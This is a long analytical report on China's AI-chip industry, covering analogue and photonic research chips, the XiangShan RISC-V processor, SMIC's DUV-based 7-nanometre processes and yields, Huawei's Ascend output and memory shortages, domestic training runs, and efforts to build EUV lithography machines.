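In an experiment, the team inverted a 16-by-16 matrix with 24-bit precision. After ten rounds, the relative error was about one part in ten million, according to a Chinese report reposted by NetEase. This is an advance because low precision was the main reason engineers gave up analogue computers.

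The claim that the chip is 1,000 times as fast as Nvidia's H100 is much less certain. It depends on future improvements, according to Peking University's *China’s analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025), and applies to 128-by-128 matrices, which have 64 times as many entries as the one in the precision experiment. The comparison also favours the analogue chip, because inverting a small matrix takes many short steps that depend on each other, which leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic units idle. Neural networks mostly multiply large matrices, which GPUs do very well.

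Sun expects the chip to complement GPUs. It would do the matrix inversions that some training methods need, though most developers of large models use methods that avoid them. Mobile phone masts may be a better first market. A mast with many antennas receives a mixture of signals from different phones and can separate them by solving fairly small matrix equations. The Peking team tested its device on this task and matched the accuracy of digital processors.

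The team had the chip made with a commercial process, so it is closer to production than WUJI. But resistive memory cells drift over time and wear out when they are rewritten often, as they would be during training. Large grids are also hard to make. *BlockAMC* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), from Sun's group, proposes splitting a big matrix into blocks that smaller grids can handle. Most such circuits can perform only one type of calculation, but Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed one whose connections can be rearranged to perform others.

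Converting signals between analogue and digital form is another problem. Ulmann and colleagues warn that in a network with many layers, the converters can use more energy and take up more space than the calculation itself.

### Tsinghua's Taichi chip

Tsinghua's Taichi chip calculates with light. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) explains that it combines adjustable interferometers with diffractive units. An interferometer splits a beam in two, delays one half and recombines the halves, so they strengthen or cancel each other. Changing the delay changes the number by which the chip multiplies its input. A diffractive unit spreads light from many inputs over many outputs at once, usually in a fixed pattern.

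The combination saves space. Doubling the number of inputs quadruples the interferometers in a grid but only doubles the elements in a diffractive layer, according to *Integrated photonic computing* (2026).

Taichi's designers reported 160 trillion operations per second per watt. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, but the two figures are not comparable because Taichi's is for the chip alone, while the H100's power rating includes its memory. Figures in *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) show how much this can matter for another photonic accelerator, PACE, which performs 4.21 trillion operations per second per watt excluding its laser and 2.38 trillion including it. With the laser included, PACE is about as efficient as an H100.

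Photonic chips also have trouble with precision, because noise changes the brightness of the light. *Sophisticated deep learning with on-chip optical diffractive tensor processing* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of an earlier Tsinghua design on simple image recognition. The design reached 91.63 per cent accuracy on ten types of clothing and 86.25 per cent on photographs from four categories. Digital networks had already scored higher on a ten-category version of the photograph test.

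The components of a photonic chip cannot be much smaller than the wavelength of its light, typically about 1.5 micrometres. Older factories can therefore make photonic chips without EUV machines, which is attractive for China. But these chips have room for far fewer parameters than a large language model needs.

Photonic chips are also difficult to reprogram. *Ultrafast Reconfigurable Topological Photonic Processing Accelerator* (2025) notes that the weights in diffractive networks are fixed, and that the heaters often used to adjust other designs draw milliwatts each. At one milliwatt per heater, a 64-by-64 grid would use about 4 watts just to hold its settings. Fixed weights might be acceptable in a camera that always detects the same objects, but an AI company that updates its models every few months would need new chips each time.

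### XiangShan: giving the design away

XiangShan, the open-source processor from Bao Yungang's group at ICT, is much more conventional. It is a general-purpose RISC-V processor made of ordinary silicon transistors. In an AI server, such a processor runs the operating system and assigns work to the accelerators. Any company can use or change the design without paying for a licence.

In March 2026 Bao called XiangShan the most powerful open-source RISC-V processor in the world. It scored 16.5 points per gigahertz on SPEC CPU2006, a standard test, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Advances Open-source Chip Ecosystem with RISC-V Breakthroughs* (2026).

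Points per gigahertz measure how much work a processor does in each clock cycle. They are a good measure of the architects' skill, but a buyer also cares about clock speed, which depends partly on the foundry. XiangShan would score 33 points at 2 gigahertz and about 50 at 3 gigahertz. The benchmark's publisher replaced it in 2017, so the score is hard to compare with those of the latest commercial processors.

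Bao said that XiangShan was already in use in AI, cloud computing and industrial controls, but he gave no sales figures. The project's size is better evidence that the academy wants companies to use it. More than 600 of the academy's researchers work on RISC-V hardware and 400 on software, including an operating system designed for XiangShan. Companies will not adopt a processor without thorough testing, documentation and bug fixes. These tasks lead to few papers, so a university group would struggle to find people to do them.

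XiangShan's developers also avoid the problem that held back WUJI. They provide a design that others can copy for free and leave layout and manufacturing to the companies that adopt it.

### Professors with company posts

Chinese rules increasingly encourage researchers to work with companies. Since 2015, scientists at state institutions have had a right to at least half of the net income when their employer sells or licenses their invention. Guidelines from 2017 let them take up to three years' leave to start a company without losing their post. Under the 2026–30 five-year plan, researchers may start companies or hold a second job and be paid for both, according to Xinhua.

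Some provinces also place academics in companies. In Jiangxi, more than 1,100 researchers work as "science and technology officers" at about 500 companies. One is Zhuo Haiou, a materials researcher at Nanchang University, who joined a copper company in 2023. After about a year of experiments, Zhuo's team developed a grooved copper pipe for cooling processors and GPUs. The company now makes more than 100 million yuan's worth of the pipe a year.

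The Jiangxi scheme has produced more than 1 billion yuan in direct economic benefits, or about 2 million yuan per company, Xinhua reports. It covers 12 fields, including medicine and renewable energy, so the total is a poor measure of its benefits to the chip industry. Zhuo's case does show where a professor can be most useful, since the company already knew how to make pipes in quantity and needed help with a materials problem.

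Yuanjiwei's chairman helped lead the research behind WUJI, but nobody has ever mass-produced chips from the material WUJI uses, so the company cannot hire people who already know how to do it. Cambricon had an easier start because TSMC could make its chips with a process that already worked.

### Wei Shaojun's case for different designs

Wei Shaojun is a Tsinghua professor, head of the start-up Dongfang Suanxin and vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. In *China’s Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (Caixin, 2025), an essay based on a speech, he argues that China should look for its own path in AI chips.

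Wei argues that the United States wants to keep China at least two generations behind in chip manufacturing. But shrinking transistors is becoming harder for everyone, so future progress will come more from the architecture of chips and whole computing systems. China has the resources to build very large systems from less advanced chips. Chinese AI developers still depend heavily on American chips, and Wei hopes "disruptive" designs can end that dependence. He concedes that China is still short of original, fundamental ideas.

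Wei also points out that Chinese factories now make half of the chips the country uses, up from 13.5 per cent in 2013. That figure includes simple chips for cars and household appliances, so it is weak evidence about AI accelerators.

The best technical argument for Wei's approach is that many AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Dongfang Suanxin's vertical stacking could reduce the wait, because putting memory directly on top of the logic die makes the connections much shorter and leaves room for many more of them. If a stacked chip made with an older process did half as many calculations per second as a rival but read its memory twice as fast, it could generate text for a single user about twice as fast.

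In training, however, the chip uses each parameter for many examples at once, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, so the same stacked chip would take about twice as long as its rival. Older transistors also use more energy per calculation. China can make up for some of this by building more chips and power stations, but that requires more working wafers from the same factories.

Stacking also creates a heat problem, because the logic die warms the memory above it and DRAM loses its stored charge faster when hot.

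Foreign companies can also copy a good architecture. AMD has sold accelerators with vertically stacked dies since 2023, and it can combine stacking with TSMC's newer processes. A better design may therefore improve Chinese chips a lot without closing the gap with foreign chips. An unusual design would also need new software.

Wei has a commercial interest in the idea. Dongfang Suanxin could answer many of these doubts by letting outsiders test a finished chip. To mass-produce the chip, the company would need a foundry with spare capacity and reliable die-bonding machines.

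## Huawei and SMIC: making AI chips without EUV machines

SMIC is China's only foundry with a 7-nanometre-class process, according to James (2026) in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Fifteen Chinese chipmakers are competing for its limited capacity, Liang and Li (2026) report in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. Huawei, the most important of them, sells more accelerators than any other Chinese company. SMIC's engineers learned first from Taiwan and later by making Huawei's phone chips. Huawei now ships hundreds of thousands of accelerators a year, but many have contained foreign parts, and memory is in short supply.

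### How SMIC learned to make chips

Richard Chang founded SMIC in Shanghai in 2000. He had worked at Texas Instruments for about 20 years and then run a Taiwanese foundry, which TSMC bought that year. Chang took experienced engineers to Shanghai and recruited more from TSMC. These engineers had started up chip factories before, so they brought the kind of tacit knowledge that TSMC later had to send to Arizona.

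TSMC sued SMIC in California in December 2003, alleging that SMIC had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and asked some of them to bring trade secrets. SMIC settled in 2005 for $175 million. TSMC sued again in 2006, accusing SMIC of breaking the settlement, and a jury found for TSMC in November 2009. SMIC then agreed to pay another $200 million and hand over about 8 per cent of its shares, and Chang resigned.

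The technology in dispute was mostly around the 130-nanometre generation, so it cannot explain how SMIC reached 7 nanometres. SMIC also learned from foreign companies with their consent. IBM licensed it a 45-nanometre process in 2007. Qualcomm helped it with 28 nanometres from 2014, but SMIC still started 28-nanometre production about four years after TSMC. In 2015 SMIC formed a company with Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian research centre imec to develop a 14-nanometre process.

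Liang Mong-song became SMIC's co-chief executive in October 2017. He had studied at Berkeley under Chenming Hu, whose group developed the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up like a fin so the gate can control it from three sides. Liang then spent 17 years at TSMC. He joined Samsung in 2011, and TSMC sued him. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld a ban on his working for Samsung until the end of that year, but Samsung was already making 14-nanometre FinFET chips in volume, slightly ahead of TSMC's comparable process.

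SMIC began volume production of 14-nanometre FinFET chips in late 2019. Liang tried to resign in December 2020 because SMIC had appointed another TSMC veteran, Chiang Shang-yi, as vice-chairman without consulting him, but he eventually stayed. In his resignation letter, Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years, and that other companies would have needed ten or more.

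The letter was hardly neutral, but later discoveries support its timeline. In July 2022 the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine. Mining chips are small and repeat one circuit many times, which makes them a sensible first product for a new process. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a far more complex 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

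Liang had seen two other companies develop FinFETs, so he could steer SMIC away from approaches that had already failed. But his engineers had to find the right setting for every machine in a Shanghai factory themselves, and they practised by making millions of chips for Huawei's phones.

### Printing fine lines with DUV machines

A lithography machine can only print lines that are a certain distance apart. The smallest pitch, meaning the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, is roughly

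$$p = 2k\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and $k$ depends on the quality of the process. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an $NA$ of 1.35. With $k$ at 0.28, which is close to the physical limit of 0.25, the smallest pitch is 80 nanometres. An EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an $NA$ of 0.33, could reach about 23 nanometres at the same $k$.

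The finest wires in TSMC's 7-nanometre process have a pitch of 40 nanometres. Engineers make them with DUV light by using multiple patterning, which builds one layer from several coarser patterns. In the simplest version, they print and etch every second line, coat the wafer again, and then print and etch the lines in between.

The second set of lines has to land exactly midway between the lines of the first. If the lines and gaps are meant to be 20 nanometres wide and the second set is 4 nanometres off to one side, the gaps alternate between 16 and 24 nanometres. Signals in the wires that are closer together interfere with each other more, and a slightly larger error may make two wires touch.

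Another version, self-aligned double patterning, avoids this problem:

1. The machine prints temporary lines with a pitch of 80 nanometres.
2. The engineers deposit a thin film over everything, including the sides of the lines.
3. They etch the film away from the flat surfaces, which leaves a thin wall on each side of every line.
4. They remove the temporary lines and keep the walls, which are now 40 nanometres apart.
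5. They use the walls as a mask to etch the layer below.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 brings the pitch down to 20 nanometres. The thickness of the film determines the spacing, so the machine does not have to align two sets of lines. The result is a field of parallel stripes, and engineers need further masks to cut them into separate wires. To cut a 20-nanometre line at a 40-nanometre pitch, they might use an opening 40 nanometres wide. If the opening is off by more than 10 nanometres, it damages a neighbouring line or fails to cut all the way through the intended one. At a 20-nanometre pitch, with the line and opening also halved, the margin is 5 nanometres.

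Exposing a layer several times takes more time on expensive machines. If a DUV machine can expose 250 wafers an hour and a layer needs four exposures, the machine completes that layer on only about 62 wafers an hour. Each exposure also adds coating, etching, cleaning and measuring, any of which can ruin chips. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for its most advanced processes, and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's.

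SMIC knew that the method could work, because TSMC had used only DUV machines for its first 7-nanometre process. Pushing the method further is riskier. Intel relied heavily on multiple patterning for its 10-nanometre process and reached volume production about three years late. SMIC ordered an EUV machine from the Dutch company ASML in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, never let ASML deliver it. Chinese-made lithography machines cannot yet replace ASML's best DUV models.

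SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, goes beyond what TSMC did with DUV light alone. Li and Yang (2026) report in *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* that a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor found some wires closer together than those in a chip made with Intel's latest process, 18A. That is impressive engineering, but wire pitch is only one part of a process. Shilov (2026) writes in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* that N+3 packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process, and falls well short of modern processes in performance and efficiency. Epoch AI puts N+3's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips reaches about 224 million.

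### Why a phone chip is easier than an AI chip

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that N+3 was good enough for phone processors but would not be viable for data-centre AI chips. The firm reasoned that DUV light has its limits, the process is new, and AI chips are so much larger that too few would work.

At a defect density of 0.2 per square centimetre, only 26 per cent of dies as large as the Ascend 910C's (6.65 square centimetres) would work. For a phone chip of 1.2 square centimetres, the yield formula $Y = e^{-AD}$ gives

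$$e^{-1.2 \times 0.2} = e^{-0.24} \approx 79\%$$

Large dies also waste more space at the edge of a round wafer. The table's figures include this loss for a standard 12-inch wafer. The defect density is only an illustration, since SMIC does not publish its own.

| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 1.2 cm² | 528 | 79% | 415 |
| Ascend 950 | 4.0 cm² | 143 | 45% | 64 |
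| Ascend 910C | 6.65 cm² | 80 | 26% | 21 |

Both Ascend chips need two dies each, so one wafer would supply about 32 Ascend 950s but only 10 Ascend 910Cs, before any packaging losses. Nvidia also splits its largest GPUs into several dies, partly to improve yield and partly because of the size limit that Biren ran into (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026).

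TechInsights is right that large dies will have low yields on N+3, but "not viable" is too strong. If N+3 had twice as many defects, 0.4 per square centimetre, only 20 per cent of the Ascend 950's dies would work, and a wafer would supply about 14 chips. If the wafer cost $15,000, the silicon in each chip would cost a little over $1,000. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of the 950 sells for around $20,000, so Huawei could easily afford to lose that many dies.

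The greater effect is on factory capacity. A million Ascend 950s would take about 31,000 wafers at the lower defect density and 69,000 at the higher one, which would leave about 38,000 fewer for the other 14 companies waiting for SMIC's wafers. James reports that SMIC used 93.7 per cent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices.

Designers can also make some faulty chips usable. An accelerator has many identical computing blocks and more spare parts than a phone processor, so the company can switch off a broken block and sell the chip. Nvidia's H100, for example, has 144 such blocks but uses at most 132. If this made defects in 60 per cent of a 6.65-square-centimetre die harmless, the yield at 0.2 defects per square centimetre would rise from 26 to 59 per cent.

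The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 per cent of Huawei's Ascend chips worked, compared with 20 per cent a year earlier. If those figures refer to the 6.65-square-centimetre die without any such repairs, the defect density fell from about 0.24 to 0.14 per square centimetre. SMIC made those dies with its older N+2 process. Its engineers now have to repeat the improvement on N+3, but can learn from the Kirin 9030 as they do.

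### The Ascend 910C and the dies from TSMC

Huawei launched its first Ascend chip, the 310, in 2018 and the larger 910 in 2019, when TSMC could still manufacture for it. After the 2020 rules stopped this, Huawei redesigned the 910 for SMIC's process and called it the 910B. The Ascend 910C combines two of these dies in one package with 128 gigabytes of memory. Joining two existing dies let Huawei make a more powerful chip without waiting for a better process.

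In October 2024, TechInsights found a die made by TSMC, not SMIC, in a Huawei accelerator. TSMC had stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after noticing that a chip Sophgo had ordered matched Huawei's. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, but the United States added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers this way. At roughly $10,000 a wafer, that is 50,000 wafers, or 4 million dies of the 910C's size. TSMC's mature 7-nanometre process has about 0.09 defects per square centimetre, which gives a yield of 55 per cent, or 2.2 million working dies. This is consistent with CSIS's estimate of more than 2 million, enough for about a million 910Cs before packaging losses.

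A later teardown found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C, as well as TSMC dies. The chip is therefore good evidence of Huawei's skill in design and packaging, but weaker evidence of what SMIC and China's memory makers can do.

### Linking hundreds of chips

A company can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Large models have to be divided among many chips, which constantly exchange results, so the connections between chips matter as much as their computing speed. Huawei has made telecoms equipment for more than 30 years and is much stronger at connecting chips than at manufacturing them.

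Huawei's Atlas 900 system, which it also rents out as CloudMatrix 384, links 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 cabinets. Huawei's rotating chairman said in a speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), that the system delivers up to 300 petaflops, or 300 million billion operations per second. Nvidia's comparable system has 72 GPUs and delivers about 180 petaflops. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's system used 559 kilowatts and Nvidia's 145, so Huawei's system needs about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of computing.

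By September 2025 Huawei had installed more than 300 of these systems for over 20 customers. A year later it had shipped more than 1,000 to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). That is at least 384,000 chips if each system holds its full 384. 董 (2026) reports in *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布* that the 1,000 systems use the newer Ascend 950, but Huawei's announcement, reprinted in Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), gives that figure for systems using the 910C.

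The next system, the Atlas 950, can link up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, though the machine Huawei displayed in July 2026 had 1,024. At full size, Huawei can no longer guarantee every pair of chips a full-speed connection. Epoch AI explains that the system's network has several levels, with 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a group and 8 groups in the whole system. Huawei advertises that each chip can exchange 2 terabytes per second with the network, but data for a distant chip may have to wait behind other traffic. Programmers therefore need to keep the chips that exchange the most data near each other.

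Huawei's simulations suggest that a cluster of 100,000 chips uses its computing power 2.75 times as efficiently if it is built from 4,000-chip systems instead of ordinary eight-chip servers. According to the same announcement, communication takes up more than 40 per cent of training time in the ordinary cluster. At 40 per cent, removing all communication would make training only 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). Communication would have to take up at least 64 per cent of training time for faster communication alone to produce a 2.75-fold gain. Huawei may have compared its system with a particularly slow alternative.

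### An earlier date for the Ascend 960

Huawei brought its plans forward in September 2026. The table compares them with the roadmap from a year earlier.

| Chip | Plan in September 2025 | Plan in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Volume supply in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Ascend 960DT | Fourth quarter of 2027 | First quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
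| Ascend 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | 2028 |
| Ascend 980 | Not announced | 2029 |

The 960DT is now due three quarters earlier than planned, only months after its predecessor becomes widely available. Huawei says the chip will be "ready" by then, which could mean anything from first samples to mass production. The schedule for systems built around the 960 has not moved up as much. 董 reports that an air-cooled version is due in the third quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled one in the fourth, the original date.

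The system has also become smaller. In 2025, Xu announced one with 15,488 chips and 4,460 terabytes of memory, or 288 gigabytes per chip. The new version has 4,096 chips and up to one petabyte of memory, or about 250 gigabytes per chip. Huawei may have rounded the total, but a shortage could also explain the lower figure per chip.

Huawei wants the Ascend 960 to be twice as fast as the 950. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make both with N+3, so the 960's transistors would be no denser, and most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies or more of them. Either would use more wafer area per chip and make packaging harder. The 970 will probably use the next process, N+4, which is only about 20 per cent denser than N+3.

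### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

Epoch AI thinks memory limits Huawei's output even more than SMIC does. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to make because the manufacturer has to thin each DRAM chip to a fraction of its normal thickness before stacking it. One bad layer can waste all the good ones, so if each layer has a 97 per cent chance of being added successfully, 78 per cent of eight-layer stacks and 69 per cent of twelve-layer stacks will work.

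Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes before US controls on them took effect at the turn of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent, or 10.4 million. An Ascend 910B uses four stacks and a 910C eight. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei had built 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from the stockpile by the end of 2025, and that a fifth of the packages failed:

$$\frac{300{,}000 \times 4 + 610{,}000 \times 8}{0.8} = 7.6 \text{ million}$$

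The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 for smuggled memory but calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, because it inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around this shortage. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which mostly requires arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which depends more on memory speed. The 950PR is meant for the first step, so it can use slower memory. Huawei calls this memory a low-cost type of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the kind used in phones, because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the computing dies for HBM. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large quantities.

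The 950DT, meant for training and generating answers, needs real HBM. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates from these figures that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, could supply enough HBM for about 240,000 of these chips in 2026, if each has 96 gigabytes instead of the full 144.

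That now looks optimistic, because Downing reported that no Chinese company had HBM in volume production by late November. Huawei could have received early batches, but probably not enough for 240,000 chips.

CXMT knows how to make DRAM in quantity. It learned partly from engineers who had worked at Samsung, some of whom South Korea has prosecuted over trade secrets. Ma says its fifth-generation DRAM process went into mass production in September 2026. Zhang reports that CXMT's third-quarter revenue was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), more than seven times as much as a year earlier, because it was making more chips and a worldwide shortage had driven up prices. This revenue pays for new factories, but it also gives CXMT a reason to keep making ordinary memory instead of HBM, which takes about three times as many wafers for the same number of gigabytes. Many of the first HBM stacks will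 also fail.

### How many chips does Huawei make?

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely, partly because they measure different things. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI puts the actual number at 800,000. Its estimate includes chips with TSMC dies and stockpiled memory, so Kessler's figure may be closer to what China could have produced on its own.

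Bloomberg reported in September 2025, citing people familiar with the plans, that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. That would be enough for 800,000 chips with two dies each. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. Epoch AI also arrived at 1.5 million by adding up the sources of memory.

| Source | Period | Estimate | What it is based on |
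|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | At most 200,000 chips | US government view of Huawei's capacity |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 chips | Includes foreign dies and memory |
| Bloomberg | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million dies | Huawei's plans in 2025 |
| Wall Street Journal | 2026 | 1.5 million chips | Huawei's expected shipments |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips | 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs |
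| IDC | January–June 2026 | 572,000 chips | Shipments in China |

IDC's count, cited by Zhang, is the best check on the other figures because it covers chips Huawei has already shipped. To reach 1.5 million chips for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 62 per cent more than in the first half. That is possible if the 950PR is selling well, but the late arrival of the 950DT makes it harder. A total between 1.1 and 1.5 million seems more likely.

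The number of chips also overstates Huawei's progress, because each new chip is weaker. Epoch AI compares chips with Nvidia's H100, using 8-bit arithmetic where the chip supports it. By this measure, a 910C has about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100, and a 950 has half. Huawei's 1.5 million chips would equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's expected output for 2026 equals 23 million. Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

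The stockpile should be gone by 2027, so Huawei will depend much more on CXMT. CXMT would supply a little over three times as much HBM for chips finished in 2027 as for those finished in 2026, assuming its production grows steadily between SemiAnalysis's year-end figures and memory takes five months to reach a finished accelerator. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75 to 70 per cent as rivals such as Cambricon and Biren compete for it. Huawei's share would be enough for roughly 800,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each, or 270,000 Ascend 960s with 288 gigabytes each. Better yields would raise these numbers, and further delays at CXMT would lower them. Huawei could also keep making chips like the 950PR, which do not need HBM.

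Huawei's leaders say they cannot meet demand. Xu Zhijun told reporters in September that the supply of AI hardware would match demand around 2029 worldwide and perhaps later in China, according to ifeng's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026).

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Training runs are better evidence than shipments that Chinese accelerators can train large models. China Telecom, a state-owned operator, has trained a model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. Meituan, China's largest food delivery company, reportedly used 50,000 domestic accelerators to train its LongCat 2.0 model.

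The China Telecom cluster would fill about 21 of Huawei's 384-chip systems. At 0.78 petaflops per chip, and if training used 35 per cent of that on average, it could perform this many operations in 30 days:

$$8{,}192 \times 0.78 \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 \times 2.6 \times 10^{6} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{24}$$

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The cluster could train a model like V3 in about 17 days. If Meituan's 50,000 chips were as fast as the 910C, they would need less than three days.

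Keeping so many chips running is difficult. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 8,192 would have a failure every five hours, and a cluster of 50,000 would have one every 53 minutes. The engineers have to save the model's state regularly, find the faulty chip and restart without losing much work. Meituan's run is therefore the more impressive of the two, though we can't tell from the number of chips how often it stopped or how much it cost.

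DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips in 2025 but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers helping on site, so it went back to Nvidia chips. Liao Heng, HiSilicon's chief scientist, told reporters in September 2026 that software had been an enormous obstacle two years earlier. He said the gap had since become much smaller because leading AI companies now write more of their own low-level code in newer languages and depend less on CUDA. He has an interest in saying so, but Meituan's result supports his claim.

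According to ifeng, Huawei is also installing and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards based on its Atlas 950 system. Liao expects six or seven Chinese companies to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years, and says they will need clusters of about this size. If the cards were all 950DTs, they would use 80 per cent of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects for 2026. Huawei may be filling the cluster in stages, or with the 950PR, which has less than half the memory bandwidth and is less suited to training.

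## Lithography machines: research institutes, start-ups and former ASML engineers

SMIC prints Huawei's chips with DUV machines from ASML, which has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. Chinese engineers are now trying to build both kinds of machine. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team in Shenzhen that includes former ASML employees completed an EUV prototype in early 2025. The prototype generates EUV light but has not produced working chips. In 2026, a state-owned company in Shanghai began making about five immersion DUV machines a year, which are simpler than EUV machines.

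### How an EUV machine works

ASML makes the 13.5-nanometre light for its EUV machines from tin. A nozzle releases droplets of liquid tin 20 to 30 micrometres across. A first laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse from a carbon dioxide laser turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose some electrons. *Influence of CO2-laser pulse parameters on 13.5 nm extreme ultraviolet emission features* (2021) explains that the useful light comes from tin atoms that have lost between 6 and 13 electrons. The latest commercial sources repeat the process 60,000 times a second, according to ASML.

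Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine needs a vacuum, and mirrors instead of lenses. Even polished metal would absorb most of the light. EUV mirrors therefore have alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each pair of layers is about 7 nanometres thick, roughly half the wavelength, so the faint reflections from all the layers reinforce each other. According to *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026), such a mirror reflects 68 to 70 per cent of the light. If the light has to bounce off ten of them, the share that reaches the wafer is about

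$$0.69^{10} \approx 2.4\%$$

With mirrors that reflect 65 per cent, it would be only 1.3 per cent.

The mask is also a mirror. The machine moves the mask and the wafer in step while further mirrors project a smaller image of the mask's pattern onto the wafer. In ASML's newest model, the stage that carries the wafer positions it to within less than a nanometre and corrects itself 20,000 times a second, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*

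### Power, optics and reliability

A more powerful source shortens the exposure, so the machine can process more wafers. ASML's current sources deliver 600 watts, enough for about 220 wafers an hour. TechSpot reports that the company has reached 1,000 watts by doubling the number of droplets and adding another laser pulse to shape them.

Besides a powerful light source, an EUV machine needs mirrors that don't distort the image. A bump one nanometre high on a mirror shortens the light's path by two nanometres, because the light travels to the mirror and back. That is 15 per cent of an EUV wavelength but only 1 per cent of a DUV wavelength, so EUV mirrors have to be far more accurate. Each of ASML's mirrors takes the German company Zeiss months to make. Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that the optics for ASML's newest model contain around 65,000 parts and took 25 years of joint work to develop.

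The source also has to keep running. At 50,000 droplets a second, the laser has to hit 4.3 billion a day, and each one leaves some tin that can dirty the nearest mirror. More droplets or stronger pulses increase the power but also leave more tin and heat to remove. *Characterization of plasmas driven by laser wavelengths in the 1.064-10.6 μm range* (Hemminga and Versolato, 2022) describes the need for a source that is powerful, stable and "clean".

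These problems require different specialists. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that the people who worked on the light source usually don't know how the optics work. To copy the machine, a competitor would therefore need to hire people from many parts of ASML and from its suppliers.

### The Shenzhen prototype

Two people with knowledge of the Shenzhen project, Reuters's main sources, said the team had copied ASML's technology by reverse engineering. ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus, while the prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor. After failing to match the size of ASML's machines, the team built a much larger one to get more power.

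The team includes recently retired, Chinese-born engineers and scientists from ASML. One recruit received an identity card with a false name and found former colleagues working under aliases. Chinese recruitment programmes had offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. This is plausible, because engineers who dismantle a machine can examine its parts but can't see how ASML adjusted them or what it had tried before.

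About 100 recent graduates take apart components of EUV and DUV machines and put them back together. They earn a bonus when they reassemble a part successfully. A camera films each desk to try to preserve know-how that would otherwise stay with the person who did the work.

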